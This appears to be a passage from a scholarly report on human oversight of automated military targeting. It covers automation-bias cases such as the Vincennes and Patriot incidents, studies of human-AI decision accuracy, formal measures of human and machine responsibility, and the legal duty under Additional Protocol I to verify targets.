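On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system was tracking the airliner, which had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported. According to the recordings, the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code, which they associated with an F-14 fighter. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. The investigators concluded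 that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to interpret the data as signs of one.

The Navy found that Aegis supplied largely correct data about height and signals, but the crew had to work out from the data what the aircraft was. They misread the evidence and passed the misreading to the captain, whose judgement depended on it. These findings contradict Kahn and colleagues, who use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification.

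On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile diving at the battery, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. It also found that Patriot crews' training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

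On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened through a habit of defaulting to automated settings.

A rule of trusting the machine might have saved Flight 655, if the crew had read the displays correctly, but a crew following that rule killed the Tornado's airmen. A rule of trusting one's own judgement might have spared the Tornado but would not have protected the airliner. Both crews had a wrong belief and little time, and neither looked effectively for evidence against it, such as a second reading of the airliner's height or a few more seconds of the Tornado's flight path. Bode notes that automation bias increases under pressure and stress, and the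 Vincennes case shows that stress can also make people misread correct information from a machine.

### When a person improves on the software

Two experiments with the same design show that human review can raise or lower accuracy (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*). In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. Putting a person in charge of the final answer therefore lowered accuracy by four percentage points. In the second, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI alone again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, so human review added 17 points.

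Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons of people, AI and the two together, drawn from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

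People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems, as an officer does when approving a nomination. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That fits the hotel and bird results, though it remains a hypothesis.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the team's own checks of that work were small, so some individual entries are likely to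 be wrong. Still, it is notable that both results had the same direction with a newer kind of AI.

These findings may support removing the officer from the narrow task of recognising vehicles where software does it better than people, but the experiments only score answers to a question set in advance. Software that beats every officer at recognising guns may contain no information about the driver standing ten metres from one. An average score also treats all errors alike. A reviewer who wrongly spares four guns and correctly saves one ambulance lowers the score, but may have done the right thing. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that improving on people alone can be the right aim where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

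### Errors that the person and the machine share

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors that are visible in the picture. If all 100 are visible, 10 get through. Now suppose that in 50 of the 100 cases a tree hides the part of the vehicle that would reveal the error, and that the reviewer sees the same picture as the software. The reviewer is just as skilled as before, but misses all 50 hidden errors and catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 get through.

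When all the pictures are clear, adding a second reviewer who is equally skilled and makes mistakes independently of the first would reduce the 10 errors to one. With the tree in the way, it would reduce the 55 errors only to about 50, so the second signature on each approval would add very little protection. Giving a single reviewer video from another angle could prevent far more errors.

A person's check therefore helps only to the extent that the person and the machine make different errors. In the bird experiment, people scored 81 per cent unaided and 90 per cent when they could choose between their own answer and the AI's. They improved because the AI was often right where they were wrong. If it had made every mistake they made, having its answers could not have raised their score. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites mathematical work that reaches the same conclusion, finding that the best way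 to combine a person's answer with a machine's depends on how far their skills overlap and how well each one's confidence matches its accuracy.

The overlap between a person's errors and the machine's can grow with use. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had sorted items with a biased AI system kept making its kind of error after the researchers removed the system, and the error spread to ambiguous items. An officer who learns what a gun looks like from a year of the software's nominations may come to overlook the same lorry with a crane that the software overlooks. To an observer, that officer would appear experienced and in close agreement with the system.

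A coin toss is independent of the machine's errors but provides no information about the target, so independence alone is not enough. A person's check needs both evidence about the target and sources of error that differ from the machine's. A person reading a summary of an intercepted call has neither if the software mistranslated the call.

### What might make reviewers better

Training has the most direct military evidence in its favour, but that evidence comes from comparing two groups that also differed in many other ways. An experiment that randomly assigned some cadets to a course on automated advice, and then tested everyone, would be much more informative. The effects of even good training may fade. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes how people lose skills they no longer practise, and how better automation makes them less able to take over when it fails. Reviewers may therefore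 need regular practice at identifying targets without the software.

Better software can also weaken the review directly. Kahn and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 300 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. An armed force could insert known errors among the nominations, with a safeguard to prevent any attack on them. Errors would then not become so rare that reviewers stop looking for them, and the force could measure how many each reviewer catches, to tell whether they are judging the nominations or only confirming them. Whether this would improve vigilance in targeting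 is untested.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not show the explanations caused those gains. Such gains could also reflect more uncritical reliance, because people do better on average by following a good system more often. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

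None of these experiments directly tested forced delay. Anna Greipl, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), thinks that time limits and other rules that make people engage critically with the output may help but are unlikely to be sufficient. The drone experiments support her doubt. Participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, and most still gave way to a robot whose advice was random, because looking longer gave them no new information. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because its flight path was about to provide new evidence. Two more minutes of video would be much more useful than a compulsory two-minute pause over a still photograph.

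*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that paying people for independent decisions reduced over-reliance and improved results, but only when the reward was dynamic. With a fixed reward, people pursued the payment at the expense of accuracy. A force that gave officers credit for every refusal might see something similar, and its reviewers' decisions would move closer to chance. Crediting officers for refusing deliberately inserted errors, and penalising them for refusing correct nominations, would be harder to exploit.

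The case for independent second sources rests mainly on the arithmetic of shared errors, since no experiment here tested them with military reviewers. Some research supports it indirectly. Design research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective measures get people to verify the output independently. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though again without showing a cause. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of that kind and found no significant gain.

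This would require the officer in the running example to do more than ask "is this a gun?" about a picture the software has already labelled. The officer could look at fresh video from another direction before seeing the label, write down what is there, and only then compare. A later reviewer could see from the record when the officer's first answer had differed from the label and which one was used. The officer could also look for what the target profile leaves out, such as the driver. Both steps take time, and the officer could not do them for all 250 nominations in a shift. The commander would have to send fewer nominations, add reviewers, or accept that some of the approvals are only confirmations.

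## Measuring the human and machine shares of an outcome

In the running example, the pilot narrowed 200 vehicles to eight and the weapon narrowed eight to one. By those numbers, the pilot appears to have done most of the deciding. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate the human and machine shares of an outcome, but their methods give very different results for the same strike. One method assigns a larger share to an officer who tosses a coin than to an officer who makes no mistakes.

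### Counting the narrowing

Information theory measures narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The pilot cut the possibilities by a factor of 25, which is log₂(25), or about 4.6 bits. The weapon cut them by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. The pilot therefore supplied about 61 per cent of the total of 7.6 bits.

The weapon did less of the narrowing than the pilot, but its share mattered more to the people in the ambulance. All eight vehicles were still possible targets when the pilot had finished, so the weapon's 3 bits determined whether the target was a gun or the ambulance. Narrowing the eight vehicles to the five guns takes log₂(8/5), or about 0.7 bits, and picking one of the five guns takes the other 2.3. Separating the guns from the lorries and the ambulance was therefore less than a tenth of the whole narrowing. A bit count can't show how much that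 step mattered, because it gives every excluded vehicle the same weight.

The result also depends on the number of vehicles counted at the start. If the sector held 2,000, the pilot's contribution would rise to 8.0 bits, or 73 per cent of the total, although the pilot would have done the same thing.

It is also unclear whether the pilot or the weapon should be credited with limiting the attack to one category of target. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of the 200 vehicles are guns. If the order to attack only guns is credited to the pilot, it narrows the possible targets from 200 to 20 (3.3 bits), and the choice of area narrows them to five (2 bits). That leaves 2.3 bits for the weapon, so the pilot's share is about 70 per cent. But if the weapon then hits the ambulance, the order did not exclude anything in practice.

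In the reverse case, the software supplies all 7.6 bits by nominating one vehicle. The officer's yes or no adds at most one more bit, but a no can still prevent a strike on the ambulance.

### The responsibility quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take a different approach. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains for somebody who already knows everything the automation did:

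human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, and Y stands for the automation's variables, which are its readings, analysis and selected action. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The human share is 0 if the automation's variables completely determine the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

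Suppose software examines 2,000 vehicles and flags half of them as guns. An officer approves strikes on 98 per cent of the flagged vehicles, and nobody attacks the unflagged ones. Overall, 49 per cent of the vehicles are attacked, so H(Z) is almost exactly 1 bit. Once the flags are known, the uncertainty is 0 bits for an unflagged vehicle, which is certain to be spared, and 0.141 bits for a flagged one. The average over both halves is 0.071 bits, so the human share is about 7 per cent.

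An officer who decides whether to attack each flagged vehicle by tossing a coin gets a much larger share. A quarter of all vehicles are then attacked, so H(Z) is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether a vehicle was flagged leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits about whether it is attacked, so the officer's share is 0.5 divided by 0.811, or about 62 per cent.

The table adds an assumption that 100 of the 1,000 flags are wrong.

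| What the officer does | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Computed human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 1,000 | 100 | 0% |
| Refuses 20 at random | 980 | About 98 | 7% |
| Refuses exactly the 100 wrong ones | 900 | 0 | 24% |
| Refuses 100 at random | 900 | About 90 | 24% |
| Tosses a coin each time | About 500 | About 50 | 62% |

The officer who makes no mistakes and the one who refuses 100 vehicles at random have the same share, and the officer who tosses a coin has a higher share than either. This is because the share in this model depends on how much the officer's actions vary once the flag is known, and random variation counts as much as judgement. If the software improved until only 2 per cent of its flags were wrong, the share of the officer who makes no mistakes would fall to 7 per cent.

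The officer's measured share also depends on which cases are counted. If the software flags only 20 of every 200 vehicles and the officer approves 98 per cent of those flagged, the officer's share is about 3 per cent. If the log contains only flagged vehicles, the flag never varies, so it cannot explain any difference in outcomes. Any officer who approves some flags and refuses others then has a share of 100 per cent, at least when the log records no other machine variable, such as a score. An armed force could therefore inflate the human share by leaving unflagged vehicles out of its records.

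The other 93 per cent is variation that the flag and the officer's action have in common, not the machine's own share. Calculated the same way, the machine's own share is zero, because the officer makes the final decision and no uncertainty about the outcome remains once the officer's action is known. Crediting the 93 per cent to the machine assumes that the machine decided the outcome whenever the two agreed. That is plausible for an officer who sees only a dot on a map, but wrong for one who identified each vehicle from separate video before seeing the label.

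### Predictions for weapons

Douer and Meyer apply their formula to a weapon that finds and classifies objects but leaves the final choice to an operator. They describe the skill of each by its sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between its average reading for targets and its average reading for other objects. They assume that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, and that the operator knows how good the machine is and makes perfect use of it.

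In the main example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The human share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the human share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little to rely on.

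The human share can rise again if the operator and the machine's designers have different priorities. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but its designers fear missing a gun far more than the operator does. They will set it to flag objects on weaker evidence than the operator would accept. If their decision criterion and the operator's differ by a factor of more than ten, a rational operator relies on the machine less, and the human share rises from under 10 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent.

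In this model, an operator in the loop has the same share as one on the loop, since both can determine whether the attack goes ahead. But the model does not include time. If the operator has ten seconds to react, it could matter a great deal whether the attack proceeds or stops when the operator does nothing.

### Computed, measured and felt shares

Real operators don't make perfect use of machines. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle and judged from its height whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, and the overlap was larger for half of the students. A red or green square showed a classification system's result.

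Each student did 100 trials with a weak system that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and 100 with a strong one that classified 87 per cent correctly. Afterwards they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. A second experiment gave 30 students the harder version of the task and two strong systems. One weighted errors the same way as the students' pay scheme. The other was biased so strongly towards catching defects that it flagged about 80 per cent of all items, and only about half of its flags were right.

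| Person and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak person, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak person, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Strong person, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Strong person, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Second experiment: weak person, strong system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
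| Second experiment: weak person, strong system that over-flags | 73% | 85% | 4.2 | 1.0 |

Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares correlate at 0.98, and the measured and felt shares at 0.94. This is good evidence that the model ranks conditions correctly, though there are only six averages and two come from the same condition. Shares can also correlate highly when their levels differ. For weak participants with a strong system, the model predicted a share of 12 per cent, but the measured share was 46 per cent.

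Weak participants who used the strong system made worse decisions because they took the larger share themselves. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system had 2.3 by itself, so they would have done better to follow the coloured square every time. They relied on the system too little, which is the reverse of automation bias, and Douer and Meyer conclude that they overestimated their own ability.

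Users of the system that over-flagged had a sensitivity of 1.0, no better than they could have managed unaided, yet their measured share was 85 per cent. Lowering the threshold of targeting software might have a similar effect. Officers would refuse more of its nominations, which would raise their share without necessarily improving their decisions.

The students' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had contributed. An officer who thinks highly of the software may therefore feel that they contributed little, even after correcting it several times.

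### How observers divide responsibility

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one person used an automated aid while another watched. Their assessments of the user's responsibility were broadly similar, but users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system rather than to their own limits, and observers made too little allowance for what the system could do. A manager could therefore blame a user who had been right to trust the system.

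*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a similar tendency in four studies with 1,801 participants. When a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was responsible, participants assigned more responsibility to a person who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the team. The paper's explanation is that people see an AI as constrained and so as a less plausible moral agent. This tendency contrasts with an officer's computed share, which falls as the software improves.

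Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such tendency in three studies (628 participants) that included military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and blamed people and machines equally. The two results may be compatible. When it is clear who broke a rule, people blame that agent, and when it is unclear they may blame the human. Meier and colleagues also found that the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, as if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide.

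### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern present the most influential formal measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that did not help to cause the outcome scores 0. The scores for different acts do not have to add up to a fixed total.

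They illustrate this with an election among 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one voter's choice could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. The scores add up to 6 in the close election and to about 1.8 in the unanimous one.

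If a strike on the ambulance needs both a flag from the software and an officer's approval, the absence of either would prevent it, so k is 0 for both and each scores 1. A score of 1 means that withholding that act alone would have prevented the harm. The scores are not shares of a whole, and rescaling them to 50 per cent each would lose that meaning. If a second officer's signature were also required, all three would score 1.

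The score does fall when acts duplicate each other. If an air-defence system fires automatically at the same moment as the operator presses the button, and either would have been enough, k is 1 for each and both score 1/2. The score also depends on what the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her score is 1/2 in a model that includes only who threw, but 1 in a model that also includes whose rock hit.

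Douer and Meyer rejected the degree of responsibility for their purpose because it is deterministic and assesses one known set of actions after the fact. They wanted an average over future cases that would help designers. The degree of responsibility is therefore better suited to investigating a single strike, where their own model does not help.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. That may be true of votes, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that people blame one agent less as they blame the other more. What people consider normal also affects what they call a cause, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of causation that takes this into account. If officers approve almost everything and the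 software rarely flags an ambulance, such a definition might identify the flag as the cause simply because approval had become routine.

### Degree of blame

The score of 1 does not depend on what the officer knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

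An officer who believes that one nomination in ten is wrong, and approves one without looking, has a degree of blame of 0.1 if the strike hits an ambulance. An officer who opened the video, saw the red cross and approved anyway has a degree of blame close to 1. If the first officer could have opened the same video, their degree of blame is still 0.1 based on what they believed, but close to 1 based on what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure, and observe that a lawyer would argue over which state of knowledge to use.

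### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a whole among the parties that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to distribute the gains from cooperation. Each party's share is the difference it makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. If a strike needs both a flag and an approval, whichever comes second completes it and gets all the credit for that order. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a share of one half.

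*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses this method to divide a group's blame among its members. It requires that the shares add up to the group's blame, that renaming the members does not change the result, and that a member whose contributions grow does not get a smaller share. An earlier proof showed that only the Shapley value satisfies all three requirements.

In the strike, however, each party gets one half, regardless of what it knew or how carefully it acted. The shares also depend on how many parties the analyst counts. If a second officer must sign, the software's share falls to one third, even if that officer never looks at the target. If there is only one officer but the analyst counts the software as three necessary programs, one each for detecting, matching and ranking, the officer's share falls from one half to one quarter.

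The Shapley value can still show differences that 1/(k+1) misses. Suppose a strike can go ahead if the commander approves it or if both deputies do, and all three approve. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other person would have to refuse before their own refusal could stop the strike. The Shapley value gives the commander 2/3 and each deputy 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the general argument that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group that could have changed the outcome, not on how many such groups a person belongs to.

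*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that the Shapley value does not always give agents an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, which blames each agent according to the share of combinations of the other agents in which it makes the difference, can assign too much blame in total. If three reviewers decide by majority, each makes the difference in two of four combinations and gets 1/2, which adds up to one and a half times the blame available. The paper proposes a method that avoids both problems but leaves some blame unassigned.

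Newer work extends these tools without settling on one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual agents when outcomes depend partly on chance, as a missile strike's does. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes measuring an agent's responsibility by how much it reduces the feasible actions of another agent moving in the same space. A similar measure for targeting might show how much a display limits an officer's options by omitting every vehicle below the threshold.

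The Shapley value is more informative when it divides accuracy instead of blame. In the hotel-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues described, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. If guessing scores 50, people add 5 points when they are added first and subtract 4 when they are added second, an average contribution of half a point. The AI adds 23 points when it is first and 14 when it is second, an average of 18.5. People therefore supplied about 3 per cent of the 19-point improvement over guessing. In the bird experiment, where people were better than the AI, their contribution is eight points larger than the AI's, regardless of the score assumed for guessing.

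This calculation would give a negative value to someone who had the final say and decided by tossing a coin, so unlike the entropy model, it reflects judgement. But it requires knowing the right answers, which is easy in an experiment and often impossible after a strike.

### Comparing designs and judging people

Such numbers are most useful for comparing designs, as long as they appear beside a measure of accuracy. In the students' results, the predicted human share for a weak person with a strong system is 12 per cent. Replacing the system with a weak one raises the share to 69 per cent, but the measured combined sensitivity falls from 2.0 to 1.1. Giving the person a clearer view instead raises the share only to 47 per cent, but combined sensitivity rises to 2.6. A rule that required only a large human share would therefore favour the weaker system over the clearer view.

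If the human share is near zero over a month of nominations, reviewers may also be approving targets without really assessing them. A commander could check this by inserting known errors into the nominations and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

The shares are much less useful for deciding who is guilty of hitting the ambulance. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the shares are averages and do not evaluate a single past event. They also suggest that the shares might help protect operators from unjustified liability. That would be fair to an operator who could not check the machine. But an officer who approves everything without ever opening the available video has a share of zero, so the same argument would excuse neglect.

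The degree of responsibility does apply to a single strike, but it gives the same score of 1 to an officer deceived by a forged picture and to one who recognised the ambulance and wanted to hit it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, although they consider both necessary for moral questions. Their degree of blame can distinguish the two officers by what each believed. But to assess an officer who could have looked and did not, someone must first decide what that officer should have known, and none of these formulas determines that.

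## The legal duty to verify a target when the work is divided

An officer who could have opened the video but did not has broken the law only if the law required the officer to look. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to anyone who plans an attack or takes the decision to launch it. They must "do everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking it. The second of these checks protects the ambulance in the running example even if it belongs to the enemy army. Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty.

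### Who must verify, and how hard they must try

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically take these precautions. Most states have since adopted a wider reading. The British military manual places the responsibility on anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Under that test, the duty binds both the pilot and the approving officer.

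The rule is harder to apply to the engineer who set the confidence threshold at 0.75. That setting may affect thousands of attacks, but the engineer did not plan or decide upon any of them. The rule seems to cover the engineer's work only through the commander who relies on it.

The drafters considered wording under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified a military objective. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on a duty to do what is feasible. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The military considerations include the danger to troops sent to check the target and other demands on the drones that could check it. An attacker who hits a gun without checking may therefore have broken this rule, while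 one who hits a civilian lorry after a proper check has not necessarily done so.

The duty to verify a target also continues until the attack. In the British manual's example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing objects on an approved list until they are attacked.

### How much doubt may remain

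The treaty sets no level of certainty. Sari collects the standards that states and commentators have proposed.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| United Kingdom | An object gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
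| United States | An honest and genuine belief, held in good faith and based on more than speculation |

In the earlier example of software that scores vehicles, 11 vehicles scored between 0.75 and 0.90, and six of them were guns. An officer who knew only that a vehicle fell in this band would have a 55 per cent chance of being right that it was a gun. That just passes the Norwegian standard, although nearly half of such attacks would hit something else. It seems to fall short of the "reasonable certainty" that the French and Spanish standard requires. Of the nine vehicles that scored 0.90 or more, eight (89 per cent) were guns. That easily passes the Norwegian standard, but lawyers could still argue over whether it amounts to reasonable certainty, because the French and Spanish standard sets no figure.

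These standards limit how much doubt may remain after the attacker has made the required effort, but they do not excuse anyone from making that effort. An officer who has a 55 per cent chance of being right and can view video from a drone overhead must still look at it, whichever standard applies.

Sari thinks the search for one fixed level is a mistake. Following other legal scholars, he holds that the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the harm a wrong identification could do. An attacker might then act on weaker evidence against a gun that is shelling a town than against one parked for repairs. This is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a weapon with one threshold in its software. Somebody has to set that threshold before launch, when nobody knows which gun the weapon will find or what that gun will be doing.

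### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty into four components. The first two are gathering information about the possible target and assessing how reliable that information is. The third, legal characterisation, is deciding whether an object of this description is a military objective that forces may lawfully attack. The fourth, individuation, is establishing that the object about to be hit is the one, or one of the kind, that the attacker judged lawful. A file on a gun can support the first three components, but not individuation.

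| Component | Deliberate targeting | Harpy | Weapon of the SPICE-250 type with wider freedom to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Target discovery and development | Weapon senses radar emissions in its area | Weapon's camera searches the area for candidates |
| Reliability assessment | Quality control | Operators set how close a match must be, and the weapon applies that setting | The same, but with features the software has learned |
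| Legal characterisation | Validation, which the commander confirms on approval | Operators, before launch | Operators, before launch |
| Individuation | Positive identification just before the attack | Weapon | Weapon, which also tracks the object until it strikes |

In dynamic targeting, staff do the same work faster. They gather information in the "find" and "fix" steps, and the legal assessment takes place in the "target" step. Tracking keeps an identification valid. If staff never lose sight of a gun, for example, they do not have to identify it again.

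In deliberate targeting, people can complete all four components, but the work is usually divided among them. Staff may validate a target weeks before the attack, and they judge it as its file describes it. Sari therefore holds that only positive identification completes the duty. Ekelhof has pointed out that even then, a force may formally identify a target from a single intelligence source that does not establish its legal status. Staff can therefore follow the procedure correctly without satisfying the law.

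Operators of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar, decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. They load the radar signatures and set how closely an emission must match them. The weapon carries out most of the remaining steps, but Sari considers its share modest because the emission it detects is also what defines the target category, so no separate judgement about what the object is is needed. The weapon also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, and it aborts if the radar stops transmitting.

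That may slightly overstate the Harpy's ability. The target category is hostile radars, but a signature identifies only the model of radar that is transmitting. If both armies use the same model, a match does not show whose radar it is, so operators have to exclude friendly radars by choosing where or when to use the weapon.

The second weapon in the table is Sari's hypothetical extension of the SPICE-250, a real gliding bomb that recognises targets by camera. With the existing bomb, the pilot allocates a target to each weapon before release. The manufacturer lets users set the policy on whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and has described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible later addition. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, ranks what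 it finds and distributes its attack among several objects.

This version does a larger share of the verification, mainly because it recognises objects by proxy features. Features such as hull length and turret shape tend to go together with being a gun, but they do not legally make a vehicle a military objective. If the ambulance has the same tracked chassis as the guns, its hull length will fit the profile, and the software may not have learned to recognise the red cross that marks its protection. Sari observes that when software changes its own profile or threshold as it learns, it is unclear whether the machine is applying the operators' legal characterisation or making a new one.

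### Whether verification can be complete before launch

If the weapon does the individuating, it does so after the operator has launched it. Whether the operator can nonetheless satisfy Article 57 at launch is the main dispute about divided verification. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues as follows:

1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot delegate that determination to a machine.
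2. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without human intervention.
3. People can therefore make the legal assessments only before activation.
4. At that point they do not know which object the weapon will strike. They must make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout its area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes.
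5. They can do this only under strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the surroundings.

Sari starts from a different premise:

1. The duty attaches to the particular object that the attacker will hit.
2. When the weapon selects the target, there is no such object at activation.
3. Nobody can therefore complete verification at activation, and the duty stays open until the weapon has identified the object.
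4. If only people could make the legal determinations, no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion.
5. The claim that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine must therefore be wrong.

Sari's first premise is supported by the text, which refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", and by court judgments. In a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia would not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, its appeal judges did not accept that the character of the zones where attacks took place made those attacks lawful. These judgments make it hard to defend an attack by referring to an area rather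 than a specific target. But they concerned attacks in which people chose the targets, so they do not settle what a person must do when a weapon will choose the target later.

For the ICRC too, the duty to verify does not end at launch, although Sari takes it to mean that operators must complete verification before then. The ICRC's statement that the legal assessments "can only be made before the activation" suggests Sari's reading when taken alone. But the ICRC also requires attackers to keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It does not accept instructions given in advance as sufficient precautions on their own, and it wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. On this view, the pilot must assess all the possible strikes before launch and then keep watching for a reason to call off the attack.

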